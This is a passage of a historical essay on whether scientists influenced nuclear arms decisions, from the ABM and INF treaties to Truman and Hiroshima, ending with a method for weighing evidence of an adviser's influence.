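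Other scientists argued that a defence would be dangerous even if the other side only feared it might work. Suppose one country installs 100 interceptors. Its rival, fearing that each will stop a warhead, builds 100 more warheads. The first country is no safer, and if the interceptors fail, it faces a larger attack. On this reasoning, governments could agree to limit offensive missiles only if they also limited defences. Von Hippel thinks events confirmed the argument, because the superpowers developed missiles with several separately aimed warheads in anticipation of missile defences.

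### From Sentinel to the 1972 treaty

Johnson's science advisers gave him both arguments, and in 1967 he decided to deploy the system anyway. Nixon, his likely opponent in the next election, was claiming that the Soviet Union was ahead in missile defence. The Soviets had been installing interceptors around Moscow since 1962.

The American system, Sentinel, met public opposition over its planned sites. Its interceptors could not hit a warhead precisely, so they carried nuclear warheads, some of them 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Army planned 17 sites, 13 of them near major cities. According to the Arms Control Association, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory learned that one would be near Chicago and gave fact sheets and talks to local activists. When Pentagon officials came to explain the project, they met an angry audience that already knew the arguments against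 it.

Nixon cancelled Sentinel in March 1969, moved the interceptors away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee invited the scientists to testify alongside defence officials. The Senate split evenly on funding the first two sites, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Von Hippel writes that the administration then decided to use Safeguard as a bargaining chip with the Soviet Union.

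Domestic politics explains much of this. People in the suburbs would have objected to living beside hydrogen bombs without hearing from physicists, and few members of Congress would have taken an interest without the residents' protests. But Nixon had already moved the interceptors away from the suburbs when half the Senate voted against them. Some senators may have objected to the cost or distrusted the military because of Vietnam, but the scientists had given them reasons to oppose the system wherever the Army put it. The physicists probably influenced Nixon's choice to bargain, and they did so through Congress after failing to persuade Johnson directly.

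A treaty also needed Soviet consent, and Soviet scientists did not at first accept that missile defences could be dangerous. Western scientists argued this to them at Pugwash meetings in the mid-1960s and in a smaller Soviet-American group that split off from Pugwash in 1964. The Harvard chemist Paul Doty organised the group with Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Some members on each side advised their governments, so arguments made in these private meetings could reach officials.

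The best Soviet evidence that the scientists' informal discussions influenced the ABM Treaty is a report Millionshchikov drafted for the Academy in September 1972, four months after the treaty was signed. Evangelista obtained a copy from the Academy's archive. According to von Hippel, Millionshchikov credited the discussions with producing the treaty and other agreements. Millionshchikov was well placed to know, but he had helped run the meetings and had good reason to make them look worthwhile. The report gives a senior Soviet scientist's view, so it is only indirect evidence of what persuaded Brezhnev.

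Soviet leaders also had simpler reasons to accept the treaty. It would stop the United States from building a large system that they might have had to match, and it let them keep the interceptors around Moscow. The discussions probably gave Soviet officials a reason to think that limiting their own defences could make them safer, but it is harder to show that they would have rejected the treaty without that reason.

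### Velikhov and the Soviet answer to Star Wars

After Reagan announced his missile defence plan in 1983, most of the American scientists who opposed it had to work from outside the government. Bridger writes that after Nixon dismantled the old advisory system, officials frequently called on science advisers to "rubberstamp" decisions. By May 1986, 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged to refuse money from the missile defence programme. Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, warned Reagan that Congress would cut the programme's funding deeply if he reinterpreted the 1972 treaty to allow tests in space.

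In Moscow, some critics were inside the government. Velikhov was a fusion physicist who had developed high-powered lasers, and Soviet leaders had already asked him to review missile defence proposals. His colleague Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Academy's Space Research Institute, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader until 1984, brought Velikhov into Politburo working groups. In December 1984 Velikhov went to Britain with Gorbachev, who took power three months later and kept him as a close adviser.

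Velikhov had also founded a committee of Soviet scientists that exchanged visits with the Federation of American Scientists. Sagdeev led several of the committee's studies. He and two American colleagues write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) that the studies advised the Soviet Union to prepare much cheaper countermeasures instead of copying Reagan's programme.

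Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) reconstructs what the Soviet government did with this kind of advice, mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. Soon after Reagan's speech, the commission overseeing Soviet weapons work had Velikhov chair a secret study of lasers and other beam weapons. The study concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000.

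The defence industry pressed for a Soviet version anyway. On July 15, 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the leadership approved two huge research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. Podvig writes that the sceptical reports had also recommended further research on beam weapons, which may have helped the industry make its case.

The countermeasures won support only after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the goal of nuclear disarmament, but Gorbachev would not make cuts unless Reagan kept to the 1972 treaty for ten years. Two days later the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile defence. In July 1987 the ministries presented plans for missiles that would burn their fuel faster, leaving less time to shoot at them, and spin so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. They also proposed better decoys and weapons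 against satellites. Most of the projects used proven technology and were fairly cheap. Podvig thinks the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their missiles while the American programme continued.

This was close to what Velikhov and Sagdeev had recommended. Von Hippel (2017), in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, says Velikhov's group convinced Gorbachev that countermeasures would work. Gorbachev put the cost of countermeasures at a tenth of what the Americans would spend. But the ministries designed the programmes, and some of the main projects had begun by 1984. Velikhov's argument had also failed to stop the industry in 1985. It became more useful when Gorbachev wanted a way to make cuts without an American concession, much as Teller's proposal had become more attractive after the Soviet test of 1949.

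Scientists' advice could also make agreement harder. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) shows that Soviet leaders feared American lasers in orbit might strike targets on the ground, and that Gorbachev wrote to Reagan about this in June 1985. Secretary of State George Shultz suggested negotiating limits on such weapons while keeping missile defence. In March 1986 Garwin and two other physicists from the National Academy of Sciences briefed the State Department. They judged the weapons feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones, and saw no reason to negotiate about them separately. Reagan took the same position with Gorbachev at Reykjavik. Westwick concludes that the briefing reinforced the American position, so the scientists mostly ratified existing policy. But the briefing also gave Shultz a reason to drop an offer that might have met one of Gorbachev's objections.

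### Sakharov and the decision of February 1987

Gorbachev was still linking missile cuts to missile defence when Sakharov returned to Moscow in December 1986 after seven years of internal exile. On February 11, 1987, von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, visited him at his apartment. Stone suggested that Sakharov urge Gorbachev to accept the cuts and ignore Reagan's programme, because later presidents would be unable to afford it. Sakharov said he had been thinking something similar.

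Sakharov made the case a few days later at a scientists' forum that Velikhov and von Hippel organised in Moscow, where some Soviet strategists criticised him heavily. Von Hippel then repeated Sakharov's recommendation in a speech to Gorbachev at the Kremlin. On February 26 the Politburo decided to negotiate on medium-range missiles in Europe separately from missile defence. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed that December, eliminated about 2,700 missiles.

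Soviet records show unusually well what reached Gorbachev. The KGB recorded the conversation in Sakharov's apartment, and its head sent Gorbachev a partial transcript, which the Russian government released in 1992. Someone, possibly Gorbachev, underlined parts of it. The underlined passages that von Hippel describes are about the power and weight of warheads, the Soviet reliance on missiles in silos, and whether Sakharov could travel abroad, not the link between missile cuts and missile defence. The transcript is therefore good evidence that the conversation reached Gorbachev, but weak evidence that it influenced him.

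Gorbachev gave the forum some credit in his book *Perestroika*, published later in 1987. He wrote that his discussions with the participants "made a great impression on me", and that he and the Politburo then decided to "untie the Reykjavik package". He was writing within months of the decision, but he was also presenting himself as a leader who listened to the world's intellectuals, and the passage does not name Sakharov.

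Westwick doubts that Sakharov, who had returned from exile only weeks earlier and had not worked on weapons since 1968, could have shifted national policy alone. Gorbachev had asked his advisers in March 1986, while Sakharov was still in exile, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" On February 25, the day before the Politburo met, his close adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memo urging the separation, mainly because of its likely effect on European and American opinion. That month, a Soviet commission cancelled the laser and targeting experiments on a large military spacecraft due for launch in May. Podvig attributes the cancellation to the leadership's growing concern, after Reykjavik, about how such tests would affect negotiations.

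The February decision also changed less than is often claimed. It covered only medium-range missiles, and Westwick finds that the Soviet Union kept linking missile defence to the talks on long-range missiles until 1989. Podvig thinks it had effectively dropped the issue by the Washington summit of 1987. Sakharov's speech was one of several things that pushed Gorbachev towards a step he was already considering. It may have made the decision easier to defend, because Sakharov had played a leading part in developing the Soviet hydrogen bomb and his understanding of weapons was hard to question.

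### Money, pressure and Gorbachev's own convictions

The timing of Soviet concessions gives some support to the claim that Reagan's missile defence plan forced them. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Soviet documents show Moscow changing its position to meet American demands, first by separating the issues and then by giving up the newly deployed Oka missile. But Podvig found no sign that Soviet leaders considered trading long-range missiles for limits on the American programme. They were prepared to postpone cuts instead. He concludes that Reagan's programme hindered arms control and strengthened the people in Moscow who wanted to continue the arms race.

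Economic decline is a more serious alternative explanation. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy but given only "a few bare-bones accounts" of the economic incentives behind it. They have a point, because a historian who studies only the scientists will naturally find that they mattered. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that the country had to free itself from the burden of the arms race.

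Podvig's documents suggest that the economy only partly explains Soviet decisions on missile defence. Most of the Soviet projects in the 1985 programmes had existed before Reagan's speech, and many never got beyond paper, so responding to him probably added little to the economic burden. Moving money from weapons to civilian needs became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988, after the main decisions had been made. The weak economy gave Gorbachev a reason to want cuts, but he also needed to know whether he could make them safely while American research continued, and Velikhov and Sagdeev offered an answer.

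Gorbachev's own convictions are the hardest rival explanation to separate from scientists' influence. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe him as committed from the start to ending an arms race that he thought dangerous to humanity and ruinous to the economy. They also find that his January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons came from the General Staff, whose planners had begun to realise in the 1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would destroy their own army's chances. Abrams, by contrast, writes that Gorbachev's later abolition proposal at Reykjavik did not come from creative thinking in the defence and foreign ministries. The General Staff's archives remain closed, so historians may still be underestimating how much of the new policy began with the General Staff.

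Scientists nevertheless benefited for a time under Gorbachev from the centralised Soviet system. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) finds that after the system changed in 1989, Soviet and foreign disarmament advocates could promote their ideas more freely but had less success in getting them adopted. The leadership had been hard to reach under the older, more centralised system, but advisers who persuaded the general secretary had won over the person best able to change policy.

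### The moratorium and the seismic stations

Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He meant the halt to last until the end of the year but extended it through 1986. Evangelista counts testing among the issues on which disarmament advocates influenced Soviet policy. But Gorbachev already wanted to end the arms race and might have declared a moratorium without their help.

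The evidence that scientists influenced what followed is stronger. Reagan would not join the moratorium, and its American opponents could point to the old dispute about detecting underground tests. Charles Archambeau, an American seismologist, had designed a system of stations around the test sites at the request of an international group of legislators. In October 1985 Velikhov proposed that scientists set up a private laboratory to detect explosions. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, independently developed a similar plan and presented it in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov got government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement.

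American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on July 9 and began setting up three stations around the main Soviet test site. They put the permanent instruments in holes 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise, and chose ones that could record higher frequencies than seismologists normally used to study earthquakes. A Norwegian recording from 1979 shows the advantage of higher frequencies. A distant earthquake produced a long, strong signal at lower frequencies, but an explosion in Kazakhstan of only half a kiloton stood out as a sharp peak at higher ones.

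The Soviet Union, which in 1963 had refused to allow more than three inspections a year, was now letting American scientists work near its test site. This change impressed members of Congress who favoured a test ban. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House passed the measure in August 1986.

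Von Hippel and colleagues took part in these events and so have a reason to present them as important, but the steps from the workshop to the House vote are easy to trace. The physicists showed Congress a working example of Soviet openness when the two governments were not negotiating a ban. This set the agenda, and it did not depend on any one person, since several had thought of monitoring stations.

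The example did not persuade Reagan, and the Senate took six more years to accept a moratorium. By the time President George H. W. Bush signed it in October 1992, the Soviet Union had collapsed and Democrats controlled both houses of Congress. These changes may have mattered more to the final vote than the seismologists' data.

Scientists had a more direct effect on a smaller agreement. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the two governments could not agree on how to measure the yields. The Soviet Union trusted distant seismic stations, while the United States wanted to put a cable in a shaft beside the bomb and measure the shock wave. Cochran, Velikhov, Sagdeev and von Hippel proposed that each country explode a bomb while teams from both used both methods. The governments did so in 1988, and the experiment showed that seismic measurement worked. They ratified the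 treaty in 1990. The Arms Control Association's account credits a few scientists with the ratification. Warmer relations must have helped, since a few years earlier neither government would have let the other's experts measure its tests.

### The JASON study of 1995

The 1992 law also required the American government to begin negotiating a treaty to ban all tests. A ban on tests of any yield revived the old problem of detecting small explosions. American officials also needed to know whether their weapons would remain reliable without further testing.

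In 1995 the government's JASON group, a panel of high-level scientists, then mostly physicists, examined the technical case for a lasting test ban treaty. They found no reason for the United States not to sign one, provided that it could withdraw if it needed a test to protect its "supreme national interest". According to the Arms Control Association, the study strongly influenced President Bill Clinton's decision to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996.

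Clinton was already moving in that direction. His administration had decided not to conduct the 15 safety and reliability tests that the 1992 law allowed, and its diplomats had been negotiating a ban since 1994. The JASON scientists answered an objection that he could not have answered himself, as PSAC had done for Eisenhower, but they did not give him the idea of a ban. He could also point to the exit clause when people feared that a weapon might one day fail. If the scientists had reported that the weapons needed occasional small tests, he would have found it much harder to insist on a yield of zero. Their advice did not persuade the Senate, which refused to approve the treaty.

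## Was there a decision in 1945 for anyone to influence?

Truman may not have known he was deciding anything in the summer of 1945, whereas Clinton knew he had to decide whether to sign a test ban when the JASON scientists reported in 1995. Sherwin and Bernstein found that Truman inherited the assumption that the bomb would be used, but he could still have questioned it. Whether advice could have led him to do so depends on what he knew about the plans and who was making the choices.

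Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb. In this account, he made one real decision before Hiroshima, to spare Kyoto, and he misunderstood it. He did not learn that Hiroshima was a city until after the bomb had destroyed it, and nobody warned him that a second bomb would follow. He then took personal control of the weapon.

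In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, a summary of the book, Wellerstein writes that scholars have known for decades that Truman was far from the "decider" of legend. Groves described the president's role as "one of noninterference". Wellerstein's new claim is that Truman misunderstood the plans he was leaving alone.

### The sparing of Kyoto

The argument starts with Kyoto, the best-documented case of one person changing a target. Groves's Target Committee met at Los Alamos on May 10 and 11 and ranked Kyoto first and Hiroshima second. According to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, scientists dominated the meeting, and the committee noted that Kyoto was an intellectual centre whose people would be better able to appreciate the weapon's significance. Planners later drew a map with the aiming point at the city's railway yards.

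On May 30 Groves told Stimson which cities the committee had chosen. As Groves remembered it, Stimson replied that he was "the kingpin" and did not want Kyoto bombed. Two days later Stimson told General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, not to bomb the city without his permission. Groves kept trying to change Stimson's mind. At Potsdam on July 24 Stimson told Truman that bombing Kyoto would be a "wanton act" that might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union after the war. Truman agreed emphatically. The final order listed Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki.

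Stimson's effect on the target list is easy to establish. Scientists at Los Alamos had helped put Kyoto at the top of the list, and the general in charge wanted to keep it there, but it came off after Stimson objected. As secretary of war, however, he was exercising authority over the Army rather than advising it.

Even as a cabinet officer, Stimson needed Truman's support to enforce his order to spare Kyoto. Wellerstein argues in an essay on the blog page headed *Announcing DOOMSDAY MACHINES* (2024) that Stimson went to Truman because he feared, correctly, that Groves and his subordinates would not accept a civilian's authority over "operational" matters. The same essay rejects the popular story that Stimson saved Kyoto because he had honeymooned there. He married in 1893, but his known visits were in 1926 and 1929. The story still appears, even in the Publishers Weekly review of Wellerstein's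 book.

Stimson's success was also narrow. On June 1 he complained to Arnold that the latest raid on Tokyo had broken a promise to bomb only precise targets. Arnold answered that Japanese factories were small and scattered among workers' homes, and said only that his airmen were limiting civilian damage as far as they could. Stimson did not stop the bombing of cities, and his defence of Kyoto did not reduce the number of atomic bombs. Nagasaki was added to the target list only at the end of July.

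### What Truman thought he had approved

Truman wrote in his journal at Potsdam on July 25 that he had told Stimson to use the bomb against military objectives and servicemen, "not women and children", and he called the intended target "purely military". Wellerstein said in an interview with William Thomas of the American Institute of Physics, *Q&A* (2026), that this entry persuaded him of his theory. He came to think it honestly recorded what Truman believed he and Stimson had agreed about Kyoto. On this reading, Stimson had probably stressed that Kyoto was a cultural centre while Hiroshima had a large military base, and Truman took him to be contrasting a city with a base. In fact, soldiers made up less than a tenth of the casualties at Hiroshima.

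The drafts of a radio address offer some support. Truman began writing the address on the ship home from Potsdam, and *A "purely military" target* (Wellerstein, 2018) compares five drafts from the papers of one of his speechwriters. The second draft, written after the bombing, described Hiroshima as "purely a military base", chosen to spare women and children. In the version Truman broadcast on the evening of August 9, the word "purely" was gone, and he said only that the United States had wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible". Stimson had shown him an aerial photograph of the ruined city on the morning of August 8.

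Wellerstein says this is not conclusive, and the drafts have a weakness he does not dwell on. The fifth draft borrows from a letter dated August 8 but still contains the word "purely", so the wording did not change as soon as the damage reports arrived. Truman still called Hiroshima a military base in the August 9 broadcast, when in Wellerstein's own account he knew better, so the phrase's appearance in an earlier draft is not firm evidence of what he believed.

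Truman's August 9 letter to Senator Richard Russell raises a similar difficulty. In it he regretted "the necessity of wiping out whole populations" and promised not to do it until absolutely necessary. In 2014 Wellerstein took this as a sign that Truman did not yet know what had happened at Hiroshima. But according to Wellerstein's later chronology, Truman had seen the photograph the day before he wrote the letter.

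Truman had also heard things that should have made him doubt that the target was an isolated base. On June 6 Stimson told him he feared the Air Force would bomb Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon would lack "a fair background to show its strength". According to Stimson's diary, Truman laughed and said he understood. Byrnes had brought him the Interim Committee's recommendation that the target be a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Truman may not have taken in what either man meant, since he was new to the job and seldom asked about details.

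Bernstein had suggested a different explanation in the 1980s. According to Walker, he thought Truman was more ambivalent about the bombing than he ever admitted, and that this might account for his apparent delusion that the targets were purely military. Truman could have written the same journal entry whether he was mistaken or deceiving himself. But Wellerstein's view that he was mistaken more easily explains why his private language had changed so sharply by December 1945, when he was drafting a speech about "the wholesale slaughter of human beings". Truman probably did not grasp beforehand how many civilians the bomb would kill, but the evidence that he did not know Hiroshima was a city is weaker.

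### The strike order and the halt

The closest thing to a presidential order is a directive of July 25 from General Thomas Handy, the acting Army chief of staff, to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces. Groves drafted it. Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on one of the four cities after about August 3, as soon as the weather allowed the crew to see the target. He was to drop additional bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so nobody had to make a separate decision about Nagasaki.

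Accounts differ on whether Truman approved this order. Willamette University's *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* states that he and Stimson approved it at Potsdam. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, writes that Stimson personally approved it and that Truman never signed it, but that officials "almost certainly discussed" it with Truman first. Wellerstein has found no evidence from the time that Truman even saw it. He thinks Stimson and Marshall, who approved the order, would not necessarily have assumed that the president wanted or needed to see it.

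Truman gave one written permission at Potsdam, which Prologue Magazine's *Release When Ready* (2005) reproduces. Stimson had asked him to approve the press release announcing the bombing, and Truman agreed as long as it did not go out before August 2, when the conference would be over. His reply shows that he knew an attack was close.

The lack of a document proves little on its own, because the two men talked at Potsdam and no record covers everything they said. Malloy's assumption is as reasonable as Wellerstein's. But Truman could have discussed the order in general terms without learning that it covered several bombs, or that a second would be ready within days of the first.

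His behaviour after Nagasaki fits that possibility. On August 10 he told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman thought wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible" and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids". Japan had just offered to surrender, which gave him another reason to wait. Still, a president who had always believed that each bomb required his approval would not have needed to order a halt, because he could have withheld approval for the next one.

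Truman kept that control for the rest of his presidency. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, military leaders pressed him to hand over the bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held. He refused and told them that "this isn't a military weapon". During the Korean War he did transfer a small number to the military, but only the president could still order their use. Wellerstein thinks the transfer was part of an unspoken bargain that let Truman dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, according to a review by the historian Eric Ross, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*.

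Wellerstein calls this concentration of power "something like atonement" and traces it to Truman's shock at what the bombs had done rather than to any adviser's argument. If he is right, scientists had little to do with one of the most lasting nuclear policies of the period.

### How reviewers received the argument

The book won a prize in May 2026 from the foundation that supports Truman's presidential library. *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (Truman Library Institute, 2026) points out that Wellerstein reinterpreted papers that historians had often cited. Most of the reviewers' criticisms are about other parts of the book. Ross finds the chapters on 1945 to 1950 less thorough than those on the bombing and on Korea. He also thinks Wellerstein should have followed Truman's influence into later administrations before calling it so important.

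In *The Burden of the Bomb*, John Lauder, a retired CIA official, says he thinks Truman's assent to the target list is the best example in the book under review of deciding without actually choosing, so he is surprised that the book omits Schilling's article on the hydrogen bomb.

Publishers Weekly praised the book as "a remarkable act of reading between the lines", according to *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Reviews*, a page on Wellerstein's website. Reading between the lines is also the book's main risk, as Wellerstein seems to recognise, since he told Thomas that he tries to be explicit whenever he makes "an interpretive leap". The older view persists. *Truman's impossible atomic calculus* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), a review of another book on the bombings, describes Truman as the man who "took the fateful decision" after a few months in office.

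### Groves and the men above him

According to Walker's summary, Sigal argued in *Fighting to a Finish* (1988) that Groves and other military commanders made the key decisions on targets and timing. Sigal thought Truman was too inexperienced and isolated to follow what was happening, and that the only thing he could have done in practice was stop the bombing. Sigal also argued that Groves wanted to justify the money and effort spent on the Manhattan Project, so he avoided giving Truman alternatives that might upset his plans.

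Groves controlled much of what Truman knew. He wrote the memorandum that officials gave the president at his first full briefing on April 25, which Wellerstein describes in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*.

Malloy's research suggests that some important choices were made even lower down. By December 1944 William Parsons, who ran the ordnance division at Los Alamos, was concerned only with which Japanese city to destroy first. In May the Target Committee formally rejected an attack on an isolated military target. Its members feared wasting the bomb if it missed, so they wanted any small target to lie within a much larger area that the blast could damage. Scientists, engineers and fairly junior Air Force officers had settled on bombing cities while Stimson was still putting off the subject.

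Walker found Sigal's account useful but incomplete because it did not explain why Truman and his senior advisers failed to take greater control or overrule their subordinates. He wrote that "the ultimate authority remained at the top". He also noted that, by Sigal's own account, Truman and Byrnes refused to soften the surrender terms because they feared the political consequences, which had little to do with Groves.

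Kyoto is a good test of this disagreement because Groves wanted to bomb the city, Stimson objected, and Stimson got his way. Truman's halt to the atomic bombing on August 10 also supports Walker, since it took only an order. But both Stimson and Truman were intervening in a process that would have continued without them. Sigal describes how most of the decisions were made, but Walker is right that the president and the secretary of war could have changed them.

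### Alternatives that officials put off

Like Sherwin, Malloy found no debate among senior officials over whether to use the bomb. The officials did argue about where, when and how to use it, and about what to offer Japan. On May 28 Grew urged Truman to promise that the Japanese could keep their emperor. By Grew's account, Truman said he had been thinking along the same lines, but told him to clear the idea with Stimson, Marshall and the secretary of the navy.

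They met the next day. Stimson favoured softer terms but said the time was wrong, and Marshall agreed. After the war Stimson said he had feared looking weak while the fighting on Okinawa was going badly, but Malloy found no mention of Okinawa in the accounts written at the time. Stimson gave a different reason in his diary, that the bomb would "govern the whole situation" and that he could not discuss it in front of some of the people present. He expected to return to the question when the bomb was nearly ready. In the following weeks, officials made important decisions about both the bomb and the invasion without agreeing on the minimum terms they would accept from Japan.

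The choice of surrender terms was therefore open in late May, and the president was sympathetic. Truman had effectively left the choice to his advisers, one of whom postponed it partly because of secrecy. Byrnes and the military chiefs might have blocked the promise anyway, as they did in July. But Grew came closer to changing policy than any of the scientists who opposed the bombing.

In *Danger and Survival*, Bundy regretted that officials had not weighed the alternatives carefully. According to Walker, one alternative that Bundy himself came up with was to invite respected neutral observers to the July test in New Mexico. They might then have given Japan a convincing warning of the bomb's power.

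Bundy's idea avoids several of the objections officials raised to a demonstration. It would not have used up a bomb meant for Japan or endangered prisoners of war, and a failure in New Mexico would have been less embarrassing than one over Tokyo Bay. The idea resembles the Franck Report's proposal to show the bomb to other nations in a desert. But the United States would have had to reveal its most closely guarded secret before knowing that the bomb worked, and Japan's leaders would have had to believe the witnesses within about three weeks. Someone in authority would also have had to be looking for a way to avoid using the bomb on a city.

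### Whom the dissenters should have addressed

The Chicago scientists sent the Franck Report to Stimson, and Szilard addressed his petition to Truman. If Sigal is right, they were writing to men who had left most of the details to others. Groves and the Target Committee were deciding which city to bomb and when, and Groves was the official least likely to welcome an argument for delay. The physicists who attended the committee's meetings had better access to those decisions than Franck or Szilard, but they were there to make the bomb as effective as possible.

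On Walker's view, the dissenting scientists were right to appeal to Stimson and Truman, who had the authority to intervene, but the scientists still had to give them a reason to do so. Stimson's defence of Kyoto suggests what kind of reason might have worked, because he objected to bombing a particular city on grounds he already cared about.

Wellerstein's account also makes Truman the right person to approach, but with a different message. Wellerstein wrote in 2014 that nobody ever raised the question of a demonstration with Truman. A plain statement that the target was a city full of families might have affected him more than the Franck Report's predictions about an arms race. Szilard's petition came closer to such a statement because it raised moral objections, and its failure to reach Truman matters more on Wellerstein's reading than on Bernstein's. This is speculation, since Truman might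 have read the petition and still trusted Stimson's judgment.

There may also have been no single decision to influence. In *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will* (2026), the science writer John Horgan quotes his friend and colleague Wellerstein, who traces the bombings to "an accumulation of smaller decisions" and a nearly universal assumption that the bomb would be used. When Horgan asked whether this meant individuals were powerless, Wellerstein replied that they could still make a difference, for good or ill.

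If he is right about the smaller decisions, a scientist who wanted to change the outcome had to reach the people responsible for each one before they made it. The Target Committee rejected isolated military targets a month before Franck and his colleagues finished their report.

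## What evidence would show that an insider changed a decision

Even a scientist who had reached the Target Committee in time might only have told its members what they already thought, and a historian reading the minutes could mistake that agreement for persuasion.

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), illustrated the problem with a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual route does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on. Dahl treated power and influence as the same thing for this purpose and measured them by that difference. If p₁ is the probability that an official does something when the adviser acts, and p₂ is the probability that she does it when he does nothing, then the adviser's power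 over that choice is:

M = p₁ − p₂

In one of Dahl's examples, a president's television appeal raises the chance of a Senate tax increase from 0.1 to 0.4, so M, the difference, is 0.3. If M is zero, the advice only ratified the decision, however closely the two agree. M is negative when a request makes the action less likely, as with a boy who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn.

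Historians can never directly observe how likely a decision would have been without the insider, because each decision happened only once. James Fearon argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that researchers who cannot run experiments have only two options. They can imagine the same case without the suspected cause, or they can look for real cases that resemble it but lack the cause.

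Many historians distrust the first method. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's rule that a historian "should never deal in speculations about what did not happen". But Richard Ned Lebow's *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on assumptions, logic and evidence. Taylor's rule would also exclude both sides of the argument about Hiroshima, because even the claim that the Scientific Panel made no difference is a claim about what would have happened without it.

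### Five checks

Dahl's conditions and Fearon's two methods suggest five questions to ask about any piece of advice.

1. Did the advice come before the decision? Dahl imagines a company whose president announces every new policy and gets immediate obedience. If the head of sales proposed each policy to him first, the head of sales has more power than the announcements suggest. The difficulty for historians is that officials often make up their minds well before they sign anything.
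2. Did it reach the person who decided? Without some connection between two people, neither can have power over the other, so this check rules out many claims early. Fame and access are only what Dahl calls the base of power, resources that have no effect until someone uses them.
3. Did that person's recorded view then move? Dahl describes a "chameleon", a senator who has no opinions and always votes for the side he expects to win. A count of votes would rank him among the most powerful senators. To find him out, a historian needs to know what everyone thought beforehand.
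4. Could something else explain the change? An official may have read a newspaper, lost an election or heard about an enemy's test in the same week.
5. Did similar cases without the advice come out differently? This is Fearon's second method, and its weakness is that two cases may differ in some other way that matters.

The checks differ in strength. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, calls a check a "hoop test" if a claim must pass it to survive but gains little support from passing. The first two checks are hoop tests. Passing a "smoking-gun" test strongly supports a claim, while failing it weakens the claim only modestly. A recorded change of mind is close to a smoking-gun test if the historian can rule out other causes. The fifth check is usually weaker than either kind, because no two nuclear decisions are much alike.

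### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an official approved a new missile after an adviser had argued for it. Before looking at the evidence, a historian thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the adviser influenced the decision and an 80 per cent chance that he only ratified it. She then considers two pieces of evidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if he influenced the decision | Chance of finding it if he ratified it | Ratio |
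|---|---|---|---|
| The official later praises the adviser | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| The official's papers record a reversal just after they met | 40% | 5% | 8 |

By Bayes' rule, the historian multiplies her starting odds by the likelihood ratio. The starting odds of influence are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Praise raises them to 0.3, a probability of 23 per cent. A recorded reversal raises them to 2, a probability of 67 per cent.

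Officials have reason to praise a scientist whether or not the scientist changed their minds, so their praise is weak evidence of influence. Those who were persuaded are grateful, and those who had already decided are glad to have an expert share the responsibility. Five memoirs that repeat a compliment from the same source are hardly better evidence than one.

If the historian searches the papers and finds no reversal, the probability of influence falls only from 20 to 14 per cent, because many officials who change their minds never write it down. Now suppose the historian does find a reversal, but an enemy had tested a similar missile in the week of the meeting. Officials might then have reversed themselves without any advice, so the 5 per cent in the table might become 30 per cent. The ratio would drop from 8 to 1.3, and the same diary entry would raise the probability of influence only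 from 20 to 25 per cent.

### The checks applied

| Advice | Before the decision? | Reached the decider? | Recorded view moved? | Main rival cause | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bomb report, 1941 | Yes | Yes, through Bush | Conant's did | Fear of Germany | Germany had no such report and no bomb programme |
| Bohr on telling the Soviets, 1944 | Yes | Yes | Only in conversation | No change to explain | Roosevelt overruled Bush and Conant too |
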